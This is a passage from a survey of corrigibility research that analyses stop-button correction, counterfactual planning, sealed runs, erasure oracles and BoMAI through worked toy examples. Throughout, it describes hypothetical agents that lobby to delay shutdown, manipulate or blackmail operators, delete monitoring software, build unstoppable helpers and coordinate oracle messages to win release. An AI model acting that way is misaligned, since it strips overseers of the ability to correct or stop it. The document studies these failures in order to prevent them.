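*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes this separation the basis of a general design method. The agent learns a model of the real world, and its designers specify how to edit that model into a "planning world" that differs from reality. The agent finds the action that would do best in the planning world and performs it in the real one. Holtman uses the method to design an emergency stop button and a terminal through which people can improve the agent's goal, while suppressing the agent's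 incentive to manipulate them.

Statisticians normally use causal models as theories about the world, so a mismatch with the data counts against the model. Holtman uses them to specify an agent. When the planning world differs from the real one, the agent has made no error, because its designers chose the difference. This addresses the worry that learning will undo the cut. But the resulting plans may still be bad, and editing a learned model can push it into situations so unlike its training data that its predictions become unreliable.

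Holtman compared the two approaches in the comments on the LCDT post. The main examples of counterfactual planning leave the outside world as it is and change only the software the planning world's agent runs. Holtman considers such a world more plausible than one in which people keep flying burned kites, though the difference is one of degree.

An earlier paper gives the more detailed proof for a stop button. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a safety layer for an agent that earns a reward at each time step. Before anyone presses the button, the agent follows its normal reward function, $R_N$. Afterwards it follows another, $R_S$. At the moment of the press it also receives a one-off correction,

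$$f_c(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x),$$

where $x$ is the state of the world at that moment. $V_N(x)$ is what an agent that kept the normal reward function would expect to earn from there on, and $V_S(x)$ is what an agent with the new one would expect. Adding the correction to the rewards that follow the press makes the agent's total expectation $V_N(x)$, the same as if its reward function had never changed.

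Soares and colleagues analysed a similar compensation, but theirs averages over all worlds in which nobody presses the button, whereas Holtman's correction starts from the actual state $x$. If the factory has had bad luck, $V_N(x)$ is low, so an agent can't improve its prospects by having the button pressed in exactly the unlucky runs.

Holtman tested the correction in a simulated car factory. Petrol cars earn 2 points each until people press a button to stop their production, and lose 2 points each after that. Electric cars always earn 1 point each. The factory can build 10 cars per time step, or it can build 9 petrol cars and lobby to have the button pressed earlier or later. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of the sixth step.

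An uncorrected agent lobbied to delay the press at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried, and with enough power it could put off the press indefinitely. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 points stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 points the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Without any such tuning, the corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that, no matter how effective lobbying would have been.

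The corrected agent also shows a drawback of planning as though nobody could intervene. In one simulation, it could pause production in the sixth step to install an improvement that doubled later output of petrol cars. It predicted exactly when people would press the button, but it still installed the improvement, which it never got to use. Holtman nevertheless warns against saying that the agent "believes" nobody will press the button. Its calculations contain an accurate prediction of the press, and in some unusual cases that prediction affects what it does.

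Holtman's proof covers an agent that knows the physics of its world perfectly and considers every possible action. It shows that, before the press, this agent makes exactly the same choices as one that has only the normal reward function. After the press, it makes exactly the same choices as one that has only the new function. (The normal function includes an added penalty for neglecting what the agent will need after a press.) The result rests on three conditions:

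1. The best available action always leaves the agent's reward function unchanged.
2. The rewards don't depend on which reward function the agent has.
3. The rest of the world behaves in the same way whichever reward function is stored in the agent's computer.

The third condition is hard to satisfy perfectly because people may treat an agent differently if they know what it wants. Holtman argues that designers can come close enough, and gives a more complex version of the correction that doesn't need this condition. The first condition rules out what Holtman calls hostile universes. In one, a magical cat offers the agent petrol cars if it deletes its own correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying.

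The correction also leaves the agent with no preference about the button itself, so it has a reason to disable the button if doing so would increase that step's output by even 1%. Holtman therefore recommends making interference take a lot of resources. The agent's computer could require a regular, cryptographically signed message to continue with its normal goal, and people would "press" the button by no longer sending the message. To keep pursuing that goal, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key, and both would use resources that could have gone into making cars.

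Holtman claims that the design meets all five formal conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button, although meeting the condition about building other agents depends on an assumption about how advanced agents will behave. Holtman also reports that a later paper found a case in which an agent meets every condition but is still less corrigible than its designers would want.

### Making non-intervention a real option

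In all of these designs, the agent has to imagine a world that it may never encounter. Hudson's corrigibility transformation, which the previous section introduced as a repair for the outcome pump, takes "no intervention" from a choice that the agent really has, since it can refuse any request to change or stop it. Written as a formula, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$R_C = Q_G(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta \cdot [\text{accept}],$$

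where $Q_G(s, a, \text{refuse})$ is the total future score that the agent predicts under its original goal $G$ if it refuses, and $\delta$ is the small bonus for accepting.

Suppose the factory agent could veto resets. If it refused a reset, plain reports would earn 80 and flattering reports 75. Accepting would add $\delta$ to either score, so the agent would do best by writing plain reports and accepting, for a reward of $80 + \delta$. Apart from this bonus, the scores are the same as under $do(\text{none})$.

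Hudson defines corrigibility by a similar counterfactual. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where requests sent through the proper channels never changed its goal. Hudson's main theorem is that the transformation makes any goal corrigible as long as the goal doesn't value avoiding changes for its own sake. The theorem also establishes that the new goal performs as well as the old one, assuming that the world responds the same way to agents with different goals, apart from some chance that a goal change doesn't happen. This assumption is close to Holtman's third condition.

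The theorem measures performance only up to the first request. A factory agent with a transformed goal would still choose the steady plan even when resets were common, and would finish with fewer widgets on average. Hudson's guarantee would still hold, because widgets made after the reset order don't count. "No performance penalty" therefore doesn't cover how well an agent prepares for interventions, even if its operators want it to prepare.

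Because refusing is a real action, designers can check the agent's predictions about it. When nobody sends a request, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so ordinary experience provides data on both. Hudson also suggests occasionally letting the agent's refusals take effect during training, so that it keeps learning what happens after it refuses. An error in the prediction could still lead the agent to choose the wrong action, but it can't remove the agent's reason to accept, because the same prediction goes into the reward for both versions of an action.

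Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In one, small neural networks learned to cross a room with two tiles, each of which had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown. One tile stood for a proper request and the other for an improper one, and each had a button that disabled it. Hudson wanted the agents to disable only the improper tile. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the proper shutdown 89% of the time, and 92% of the time when the improper tile was already off. These rates are about the maximum possible, given the 90% chance of a request. No other type of agent, including those that received a large reward for shutting down, accepted more than 10% of the time. Agents that had no way to refuse often disabled the proper tile instead, including in 80% of runs when the improper one was already off.

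The second test changed an agent's goal instead of stopping the agent. The agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking certain "supervised" unripe fruit usually triggered a request to switch to a policy that collected only ripe fruit. In the worlds with the most fruit, agents with the transformed goal accepted the change 98% of the time, compared with 5% for standard agents. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.33 pieces compared with 7.82 for the standard agents, and they also collected less ripe fruit. A large reward for accepting changes worked almost as well as the transformation in the worlds with the most fruit, but less well where fruit was scarce. It also often led agents to ignore ripe fruit beside them and look for supervised fruit instead.

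These results show that simple networks can learn the intended pattern when designers give them a veto and label the proper requests. The networks didn't have to model the people behind the requests, so the tests provide little evidence about an agent that could predict when its operators were likely to step in. The behaviour Hudson intended in the first gridworld also included disabling the improper tile. An operator who edits the factory directly, without sending a request the agent could refuse, would be like that tile, and the agent would still have a reason to prevent the edit.

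## Can interventions be ruled out while the run lasts?

The agents in the previous section plan as though nobody will intervene, even when somebody is about to. Designers could instead try to make that assumption true, so that an agent with accurate beliefs would have no intervention to predict or prevent. They could have the agent stop at the first sign of interference, so that it never works in a sandbox someone has disturbed, or they could keep the operators away from the sandbox until the run is over.

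### An agent that stops itself

Armstrong describes an AI that lives in a virtual machine and knows its rules exactly. It considers two hypotheses:

- $H_1$: the virtual world always follows its rules.
- $H_2$: random bits in the virtual world sometimes flip.

A program that runs correctly never breaks its own rules. So if $H_2$ is true, something in the real world is disturbing the program, such as a hardware fault or an operator's edit. The AI also has a button that ends the virtual world, including the AI, and sends the operators a signal. Its utility function is

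$$u^* = r^{T_B}\big((u \mid H_1) + (2 \mid H_2)\big).$$

Here $u$ is the score on the sandboxed goal, which lies between 0 and 1, $T_B$ is the time step at which the AI presses the button, and $r$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. In an undisturbed world the AI gets $u$. In a disturbed world it gets 2, which is more than it could ever earn by working, and the discount makes this payment smaller the longer it waits. The AI therefore works on $u$ while it is confident in the rules and presses the button once it has finished. If it becomes suspicious enough, it presses the button immediately. (Armstrong thought that the formula could probably be improved.)

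The AI's model of the virtual world includes the AI itself. If it found that it had abilities the rules couldn't explain, it would count that as evidence of interference and stop.

Armstrong proved a theorem about how suspicious the AI needs to be, for a version in which it earns a reward every turn. An ordinary turn earns between $a$ and 1, and these rewards count in the proof only if the world is undisturbed. Stopping in a disturbed world earns $R'$. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes each turn's reward worth less than the one before.

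Suppose the AI thinks that the world is disturbed with probability $p$. Stopping now is worth $pR'$. The best that can come of waiting is that the AI learns the truth on the next turn. It then either stops and collects a slightly smaller payment, or earns the full reward forever, so waiting is worth at most $p\gamma R' + (1-p)/(1-\gamma)$. It follows that the AI stops at once if

$$R' > \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

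At a lower level of suspicion, $q$, working forever is worth at least $(1-q)a/(1-\gamma)$. The AI therefore keeps working if

$$R' < \frac{1-q}{q} \cdot \frac{a}{1-\gamma}.$$

Designers can choose $R'$ and $a$ to satisfy both conditions whenever

$$\frac{(1-p)/p}{(1-q)/q} < 1 - \gamma.$$

Suppose they want an AI that never stops while its suspicion is below 0.1, so that $(1-q)/q = 9$. With a discount factor of 0.9, $(1-p)/p$ has to be below 0.9, so the lowest suspicion above which they can guarantee that the AI stops is about 0.53. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 0.92.

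For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $R' = 80$, an idle turn in the factory earns 0.9, and the most productive turn earns 1. At a suspicion of 0.6, stopping is worth 48 and waiting is worth at most 47.2, so the agent stops. At 0.1, stopping is worth 8 and working is worth at least 8.1, so it keeps working. At 0.3, the agent's choice depends on how soon it expects to learn more. Stopping is worth 24, while waiting is worth up to 28.6 if the next turn will settle the question, but working on without ever finding out is worth at most 7.

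The uncertain range is wider for a patient agent, because it loses little by waiting another turn for evidence. Designers can narrow the range by asking for a guarantee only when suspicion has been high for several turns. For $n$ turns, $\gamma^n$ replaces $\gamma$ in the condition. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 turns, the threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.22, but the agent may then work for 50 turns in a sandbox that someone has disturbed.

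### Why the agent must not suspect its operators

The agent in this example can earn at most 10 by working in an undisturbed world, but 80 by stopping in a disturbed one. It would therefore have a strong incentive to provoke interference if it believed it could.

*The alternate hypothesis for AIs in virtual worlds*, another of Armstrong's posts, discusses which kinds of interference the agent should consider. An agent with a broad hypothesis is better at detecting interference. Suppose the hardware running one corner of the virtual world flips bits while the rest works perfectly. An agent that assumes a single flip rate for the whole world will be slower to notice than one that allows each bit its own rate. Armstrong concludes that the hypothesis should probably include almost every structured process that could flip bits at random.

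He then makes an exception for bits that flip in response to what the agent does, for instance because its heavier calculations strain the hardware. The agent has to be unable to consider this possibility, even though it may be true. Otherwise, it might form theories about our world and start testing them. Armstrong imagines it wondering whether humans are affecting its world and setting out "a seductive honeypot" to find out. So the hypothesis can cover only random changes with no causal connection to the agent, and it can't include complicated AIs that do the flipping.

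But operators do respond to what the agent does. They reset the factory because of what they read in its reports. The design was supposed to ensure that operators would not intervene, but it requires the agent to have a false belief about why they do.

The false belief does less harm here than it might elsewhere. An unmistakable edit makes the agent certain that the world is disturbed, whatever it believes about the cause, so it still stops. Stopping also keeps it from seeing a long series of edits from which it could work out what triggers them. The risk comes from an agent that can revise its hypotheses and arrives at the true one, since that agent has 80 reasons to act on it. Armstrong was fairly optimistic that people could test whether they had chosen the right hypothesis before running a powerful AI in the virtual world.

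He had earlier hoped for an agent that could know about real-world influence and keep working anyway. It would look for the best action that a particular machine, A, could compute, and it would know that it was A. It could then assume that A can compute anything that it computes itself. This assumption fails if the agent changes, so the agent would decide not to modify itself.

Armstrong abandoned the idea because an agent with a reason not to modify itself also has a reason to stop anyone else from modifying it. Such an agent would have preferences about the real world after all, and might set aside an isolated part of itself to manipulate that world. Soares and colleagues found the same incentive in agents that want to keep their goals, whereas here it comes from an assumption the agent needs for its calculations.

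With the self-stopping design, operators make their corrections between runs. An edit during a run would end that run. Armstrong expected the AI to break its model now and then with an absurd solution, such as setting interest rates to −1%. People would have to decide whether the solution was an insight or showed a flaw in the model. If it was a flaw, they would patch the model and start a new run. The AI would know the new run's rules exactly, as it did the old ones, so the patch wouldn't count as interference.

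If the operators reset the whole virtual machine to an earlier state, including the agent's memory, the agent has no way to notice. But Armstrong's virtual world is deterministic, meaning that each state leads to exactly one next state, so the run would repeat itself. To get a different result, the operators would also have to change something, and the agent might detect the change.

### Sealing the run until a fixed time

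Armstrong's *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs* describes a setup without the alarm. People physically confine the AI until a set time $T$, and its goal covers only events before $T$. They switch it off at $T$ and look at its output only afterwards.

In the factory, nobody would read a report until day 100 was over, so flattering reports would take 5 widgets' worth of effort and gain nothing. The agent can correctly assume in its planning that nobody will intervene.

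The seal has to stop information from getting out as well as interventions from getting in. Armstrong thought that people could safely watch the self-stopping agent work. Here they can't, because something they see might lead them to intervene before $T$, even if they aren't planning to. Suppose there is a chance $k$ that somebody looks in during the season and then responds to reports as the factory's operators did before. Flattery saved 15 widgets on average when the operators always watched, so it now saves $15k$ and becomes worthwhile once $k$ passes one in three. If flattery used up only half a widget, a chance of one in thirty would be enough.

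Sealing the run also makes the design depend on containment again, which a sandboxed goal was supposed to make unnecessary. The goal is then harmless only while the containment prevents people's decisions from affecting the run.

Armstrong's main worry was that small errors in the goal could have large effects. An agent that cares only about events before $T$ is indifferent to the contents of its final report, because nobody will read it until after $T$. Even a little weight on later events can determine what it writes. Suppose a manipulative final report would win it another season worth 80 widgets, and it gives later seasons 0.1% of the weight of this one. It would give up at most 0.08 of this season's widgets to write that report, but it would write it if doing so didn't lose it any.

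He contrasts this with two of his other designs, whose failures would be less severe. For example, an AI that estimates a number would manipulate people only through the least significant digits, because changing the others would make its estimate worse. To make the sealed design more robust, people could limit the length of the output, delete the record of the run, or arrange the reward so that the AI can't work out a manipulation without losing some reward. He felt that these additions spoiled the simplicity of the idea.

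### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

The results of a sealed run can't be used until it ends, but people often want advice they can act on now. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) offers a way to get such advice from an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The paper assumes the worst case, in which at least one of the oracle's possible answers would get people to release it, and release earns it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer.

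People could always switch the oracle off before reading its answer. It would then gain nothing from manipulating them, but it would gain nothing from being right either. So Armstrong and O'Rourke add a lottery:

1. The oracle gives its answer, $o$.
2. With a small probability, a random event $E$ hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. An automated system waits to see what happens in the world, compares it with the answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
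3. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.

The reward is

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o),$$

where $F$ is the quantity in question and $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the highest expected score to someone who reports their true expectation. A common one is $-(F - o)^2$. The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote, so its best answer is $E[F \mid E]$, its expectation of $F$ in a world where the answer stays hidden. It has no use for an answer that would get it released.

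Scoring all the other cases as zero does no harm here, because the oracle can't influence which cases those are.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the scheme with two copies of the world: the actual one, where people read the answer, and a counterfactual one, where nobody does. Only the counterfactual world has an arrow leading to the reward, so the oracle can't increase its reward by influencing the actual world and has no incentive to do so.

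Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company's profit was a fixed number. If it was published, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction, because investors and customers reacted. For instance, a company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 after the network publishes a prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

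An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do better on this measure. It would predict 10.5 for the same company, and the profit would then be $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. But it would have brought about the result it predicted. The oracle that predicts what would happen if no one read its answer is wrong by 1.8, but it has no reason to steer anyone. For some questions this tradeoff is worthwhile. As Holtman points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop coming true once someone has read them.

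The scheme works only if an automated system can score the answer without any person seeing it, and the oracle can't manipulate that system. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure without knowing what the oracle said. People who lose an answer to an erasure also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might expect them to, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Holtman's variant avoids real erasures by having them happen only in the planning world.

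A similar lottery could protect the factory. Suppose a random device selects one season in 20, seals the factory, and has a program count the widgets. The other 19 seasons score nothing, and the operators can watch them and reset the factory whenever they like. As long as the agent can't tell which sort of season it is in, plain reports are better than flattering ones, since only the sealed season counts. This allows more oversight than a fully sealed design, but still nobody can step in during the seasons that count. And once the operators step in during any other season, the agent knows that the season won't count, so its goal gives it no reason to keep working or to avoid breaking things.

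Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. It doesn't need erasures, but it must care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless alone. Two oracles could also do this: if people think messages of up to 5 bits are safe and ask each oracle for half of a 10-bit answer, the halves could combine into a message that gets both oracles released.

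### A room with one door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door, and a human operator sits in the room with it. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

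The agent's time in the room is divided into episodes with a fixed number of steps. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator comes back and starts it, and the door then locks again. No information can leave while the door is shut.

The agent chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode, and cares nothing for later ones. The causal diagram has two relevant paths:

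- Agent's action → State of the room → Reward in this episode
- Agent's action → State of the room → Outside world → State of the room in a later episode → Reward in that episode

The outside world appears only on the path that ends in a later reward, which the agent doesn't count. The agent could persuade the operator to leave the room and seize a bank or a government, but the agent's rewards for the episode are final by the time the operator has left. The agent therefore has no control incentive on the outside world.

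Cohen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result. The diagram doesn't guarantee reassuring behaviour, because the agent acts on a learned model of the world, which could be wrong. For example, the agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, instead of the number that the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience exactly as well as the true one. The agent could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later tamper with the memory.

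To discourage such beliefs, the design penalises models that use a lot of memory during an episode. Each model has a working memory of $\ell$ cells during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. The agent's initial confidence in a model is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight it would have without them. A model of the room can leave the outside world frozen during the episode and simulate what happened there afterwards. A model in which outside events affect this episode's reward must compute those events before it can predict the reward, which presumably takes more memory.

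Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if, roughly, the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their main safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode on, the agent plans only with benign models}) = 1.$$

In other words, people can make this as likely as they want by making the memory penalty harsh enough. The theorem needs three assumptions:

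1. The true description of the world is among the models that the agent considers.
2. Any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one.
3. Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

The proof is short. If the penalty is harsh enough, the agent eventually stops choosing models that use more memory than the true one. The models it does choose eventually become very accurate. By the second assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than the true one must be benign.

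In some episodes, a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions so that it can learn. A companion theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. It also asks for the mentor's help less and less often.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, look for evidence of it in ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard. For each task, they take the smallest neural network among the better-performing agents and compare its width with the number of variables that describe the task. A pendulum with 3 variables needed a width of 8, and a walking robot with 24 needed 400. They call this evidence preliminary. It is also fairly indirect, because the assumption is about adding an outside world to an accurate model of a room. A harder version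 of the walking task has the same 24 variables but needed a width of 1,600, so the width evidently depends on a task's difficulty as well as its number of variables.

The theorem's guarantee also applies only in the long run, and the agent might plan with a dangerous model for any number of episodes before it takes effect. An early version limited models' computing time instead of their memory. In an online discussion of that version, one critic argued that a model could avoid the penalty by storing its predictions in advance, so the penalty would have no effect until absurdly late. The point was conceded in a reply. The 2021 version counts a model's internal states towards its memory, so anything stored there adds to the total.

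Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument for the early period. The agent can quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, probably long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible but is much weaker than the theorem. They also admit that the algorithm is far too demanding for any computer to run, and hope its safety features will carry over to practical systems.

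### The operator is still in the room

In the diagram, the agent has no reason to influence the outside world, but it has a strong reason to influence the operator, who is in the room and types the rewards. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that any power BoMAI seeks will be "bounded in scope to within the box", and that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers. It has an incentive to give correct answers only to the extent that the operator can distinguish them from incorrect ones.

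One critic imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent will say no, because a truthful answer would send the operator out of the door and every remaining step would earn nothing. In an episode of 100 steps with a reward of 0.8 per step, the agent loses 72 if the operator leaves after step 10. Opening the door is effectively a shutdown, and the agent has the usual reason to prevent it. The same critic suggested letting the operator enter one total reward whenever they like, which would remove most of the agent's reason to keep them in the room but not its reason to impress them.

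Another critic argued that BoMAI would never solve any problem harder than manipulating its operator, because manipulation would be the easier way to get a high reward. The reply was that manipulation is probably quite hard compared with other tasks, and that a failure inside the room isn't a catastrophe, so people can adjust the set-up and try again. They could add a second person who watches the operator for signs of undue influence and can end the episode or cut the reward to zero. But this person's decisions would affect the reward, so the agent would have a reason to deceive the second person too.

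BoMAI's defender and the critic also disagreed about what a manipulated operator might do after leaving. The agent might earn high rewards by teaching the operator a world view in which AIs deserve generosity, and the operator might then spread it. The defender argued that extreme outcomes are unlikely when nothing is aiming for them, and the agent wouldn't be aiming for the world view to spread. The critic replied that trying again after each failure is a kind of search, because people who block one form of manipulation after another are more likely to come across a catastrophic one than people who give up after the first.

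The critics are right that the room doesn't protect the person inside it. But with the room, the agent has a reason to influence only that person, and only for the length of an episode, whereas the factory agent had a reason to influence anyone whose decisions might affect the sandbox. Whether this restriction is enough depends on how well one person can withstand a very capable persuader, which the theorem doesn't address.

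Cohen and colleagues also consider a more direct threat, in which the agent tries to blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside. They don't think this is very dangerous, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

Two proposed variants aim to get correct answers instead of merely convincing ones. One puts two AIs in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other rewards the agent for making the operator better at forecasting. At the end of each episode, the operator estimates how likely some event is, and the agent's score depends on the accuracy of that estimate. The sealed room matters here too, because without it the agent could raise its score by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

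A short horizon could make the walls unnecessary only if it is shorter than the time it takes for influence over the operators to benefit the agent. An agent with 100-day episodes ignores next year, but it can still gain a great deal by preventing a shutdown on day 60. Clark concedes that an agent will never take a human override into account if it plans less far ahead than its goal takes to achieve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests more cautiously that such agents could avoid seeking resources and self-preservation "at least to some degree".

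### Correcting the agent between runs

All these designs weaken the agent's interest in its operators by limiting what the operators can do during a run. The self-stopping agent treats every visible edit as a reason to quit. The sealed run and the scored seasons of the lottery allow no intervention. BoMAI's operator can still talk to the agent and open the door, and the agent gains by influencing those decisions.

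How much output the operators lose by sealing a run depends on how often things go wrong. Suppose that on each day of the season there is a 1% chance that a bug appears in the simulated factory, and that everything the factory makes is then worthless until the bug is fixed. In a sealed run of 100 days, the operators can expect about 63 good days. If they divide the season into ten sealed runs of 10 days and fix any bugs between runs, they can expect about 95.

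Short runs are therefore an attractive compromise, but they don't suit every task. If setting up the machines takes the first 8 days of each run, the ten short runs yield only about 18 good days of production, while the long one yields 55 even though nobody fixes its bug.

The operators could avoid the repeated set-up by starting each run with the factory as the previous run left it. An agent scored only on the current run would then have no reason to look after the machines, and would benefit from wearing them out by day 10. The designers could correct this by making the score count later runs too. But later runs depend on what the operators decide in between, so the agent would again have a reason to write flattering reports.

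## What can still go wrong once the incentive is gone?

Suppose one of these designs works, so that the factory agent would not give up any widgets to influence its operators. It plans as though nobody could intervene, and it expects to finish with 80 widgets. The operators rely on a monitoring program to alert them to problems, which runs on the same computer as the factory. Deleting the program would free enough capacity to make an 81st widget, so the agent deletes it.

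The agent isn't trying to hide anything, and it would delete a screensaver for the same reason, but the operators can no longer see what the factory is doing. Removing the agent's incentive to interfere with correction doesn't give it a reason to protect correction.

### Keeping the means to intervene

Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. An indifferent agent won't do either if it takes any effort. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* leaves repair and preservation out of its analysis, because they go beyond shutting down on request.

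Holtman ran into the problem in the simulated car factory, where people eventually press a button to stop the production of petrol cars. In one version, the agent would lose its ability to build electric cars at the tenth time step unless it built one car fewer at the third. An agent without Holtman's correction made this sacrifice. The corrected agent didn't, because it planned as though nobody would ever press the button, in which case it had no use for electric cars. When people pressed the button after six steps, the corrected agent built electric cars for three more steps and then stood idle.

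Holtman's remedy is a penalty of 10,000 points, which applies before the press whenever an agent with the post-press goal could expect to earn less than 5. With this penalty, the corrected agent gave up the car. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it creates no reason to lobby. But it protects only what the agent needs after a press. The widget factory's monitor helps people decide whether to intervene. An agent that deletes it can still shut down, so this sort of penalty wouldn't prevent the deletion.

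*Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, describes a method with the same gap. Under "causal indifference", the agent adds its score in a case where people order a shutdown to its score in a case where they don't, with the order set from outside in both. Suppose a clean shutdown is worth 10 and a failed one −1,000. The agent could free one widget's worth of capacity by deleting either of two programs:

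- One program carries the shutdown order to the machines. Deleting it changes the total from $80 + 10 = 90$ to $81 - 1{,}000 = -919$, so the agent keeps it.
- The other program is the monitor. Deleting it changes the total from 90 to $81 + 10 = 91$, so the agent deletes it.

The calculation takes the order as given, so it assigns no value to a program that might have prompted the order. Carey and Everitt likewise note that causal indifference gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown but not to keep people properly informed.

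The best answer so far is Holtman's advice to make tampering take effort. The operators could run the monitor on separate hardware that is of no use to the factory and takes some work to reach. They can't simply tell the agent to preserve its off switch above all else because, as Soares and colleagues warn, such an agent might use valuable resources checking over and over that it could still shut down.

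### Helpers and successors

An agent that can write software can also write other agents or rewrite itself. Arbital gives an example in which programmers add a shutdown function to a program that otherwise searches for ways to make paperclips. If the program can edit its own code and understands what the function does, it will remove the function and may try to hide the change. To prevent this, the programmers need to give the agent a goal that makes it want to keep the function, and to add one if it is missing.

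Some results avoid the problem by assuming the agent can't modify itself. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, whose work Arbital summarises, studied whether learning agents come to avoid interruptions. A Q-learner, a standard kind of trial-and-error learner, values each situation by the best one it could reach next. Interruptions don't lower that value, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid them. SARSA, another standard method, learns from what actually happens next, so it can learn to avoid interruptions unless its designers adjust it. Neither result covers an agent that could replace its own learning rule.

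The factory agent has some reason to keep its special way of planning. It judges any successor as if nobody will intervene, which makes flattering reports a waste. Suppose it could save one widget's worth of effort by writing an ordinary maximiser instead of copying itself. The ordinary maximiser would give up 5 widgets to flatter the operators, so the agent expects it to finish with $80 + 1 - 5 = 76$ widgets. It expects a copy of itself to finish with 80, so it makes the copy.

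But if flattery uses up only half a widget, the ordinary maximiser finishes with 80.5, and the agent builds that maximiser instead. The new agent expects a 40% chance of a reset, so it has an incentive to influence the operators. This protection therefore fails when influence uses up few widgets, which is when operators need it most.

Compensation makes an agent ignore damage to its own ability to shut down and to that of any machines it controls. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writes the software for heavy construction machinery. It won't accept even a tiny loss in its normal work to make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button.

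In Holtman's version, the agent can build a second petrol-car line run by a sub-agent, which either obeys stop signals or never stops. Both kinds of sub-agent cost the same to build. An uncorrected agent chooses the stoppable one because it cares what happens after the stop button is pressed. The corrected agent is indifferent between them. Holtman's 10,000-point penalty makes it choose the stoppable one again. Applying only 90% of the correction has the same effect, but then the agent also lobbies a little.

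Neither fix works for a line that makes only petrol engines. The post-press goal counts finished cars, so the agent loses no points if the engine line never stops. Designers could penalise every unstoppable helper, but they would have to define "helper" and "stopped". Holtman imagines an agent that subsidises a hobby club whose members build engines for its cars. After the button press, the agent can end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club, or whether it has to stop the members from starting another with their own money.

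Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer helpers they can control, because the agents' own plans may change. Holtman also suggests that society could make stoppable components the cheapest on the market. Relying on price seems more dependable, because an agent that is indifferent to shutdown will still choose the cheaper component.

Designers can also penalise self-modification directly. Without such a penalty, Holtman's corrected agent accepted a bribe of six petrol cars to delete its correction. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its reward function, the bribe had to reach 5,006 cars. But a very large penalty might lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites. It also makes the agent easy to extort. Someone who threatens to modify the reward function unless the agent hands over two cars will get them, even if the threat isn't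 very credible.

### Influence as a side effect

Suppose the factory agent normally sends its operators a full log each day. A one-line summary would save half a widget's worth of effort but leave out the jams. The agent chooses the summary because it values that outcome at 80.5 widgets rather than 80. Its operators then stop noticing problems and order fewer resets, so the agent has influenced them as much as if it had meant to.

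Carey and Everitt construct a similar case. An operator is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and asks for one exactly when they want it, unless the AI manipulates them. Manipulation slightly increases the AI's reward, whatever the operator then says. Agents using either compensation or causal indifference obey every instruction they receive, but they also manipulate the operator, who sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they need. The operator's average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent always shut down.

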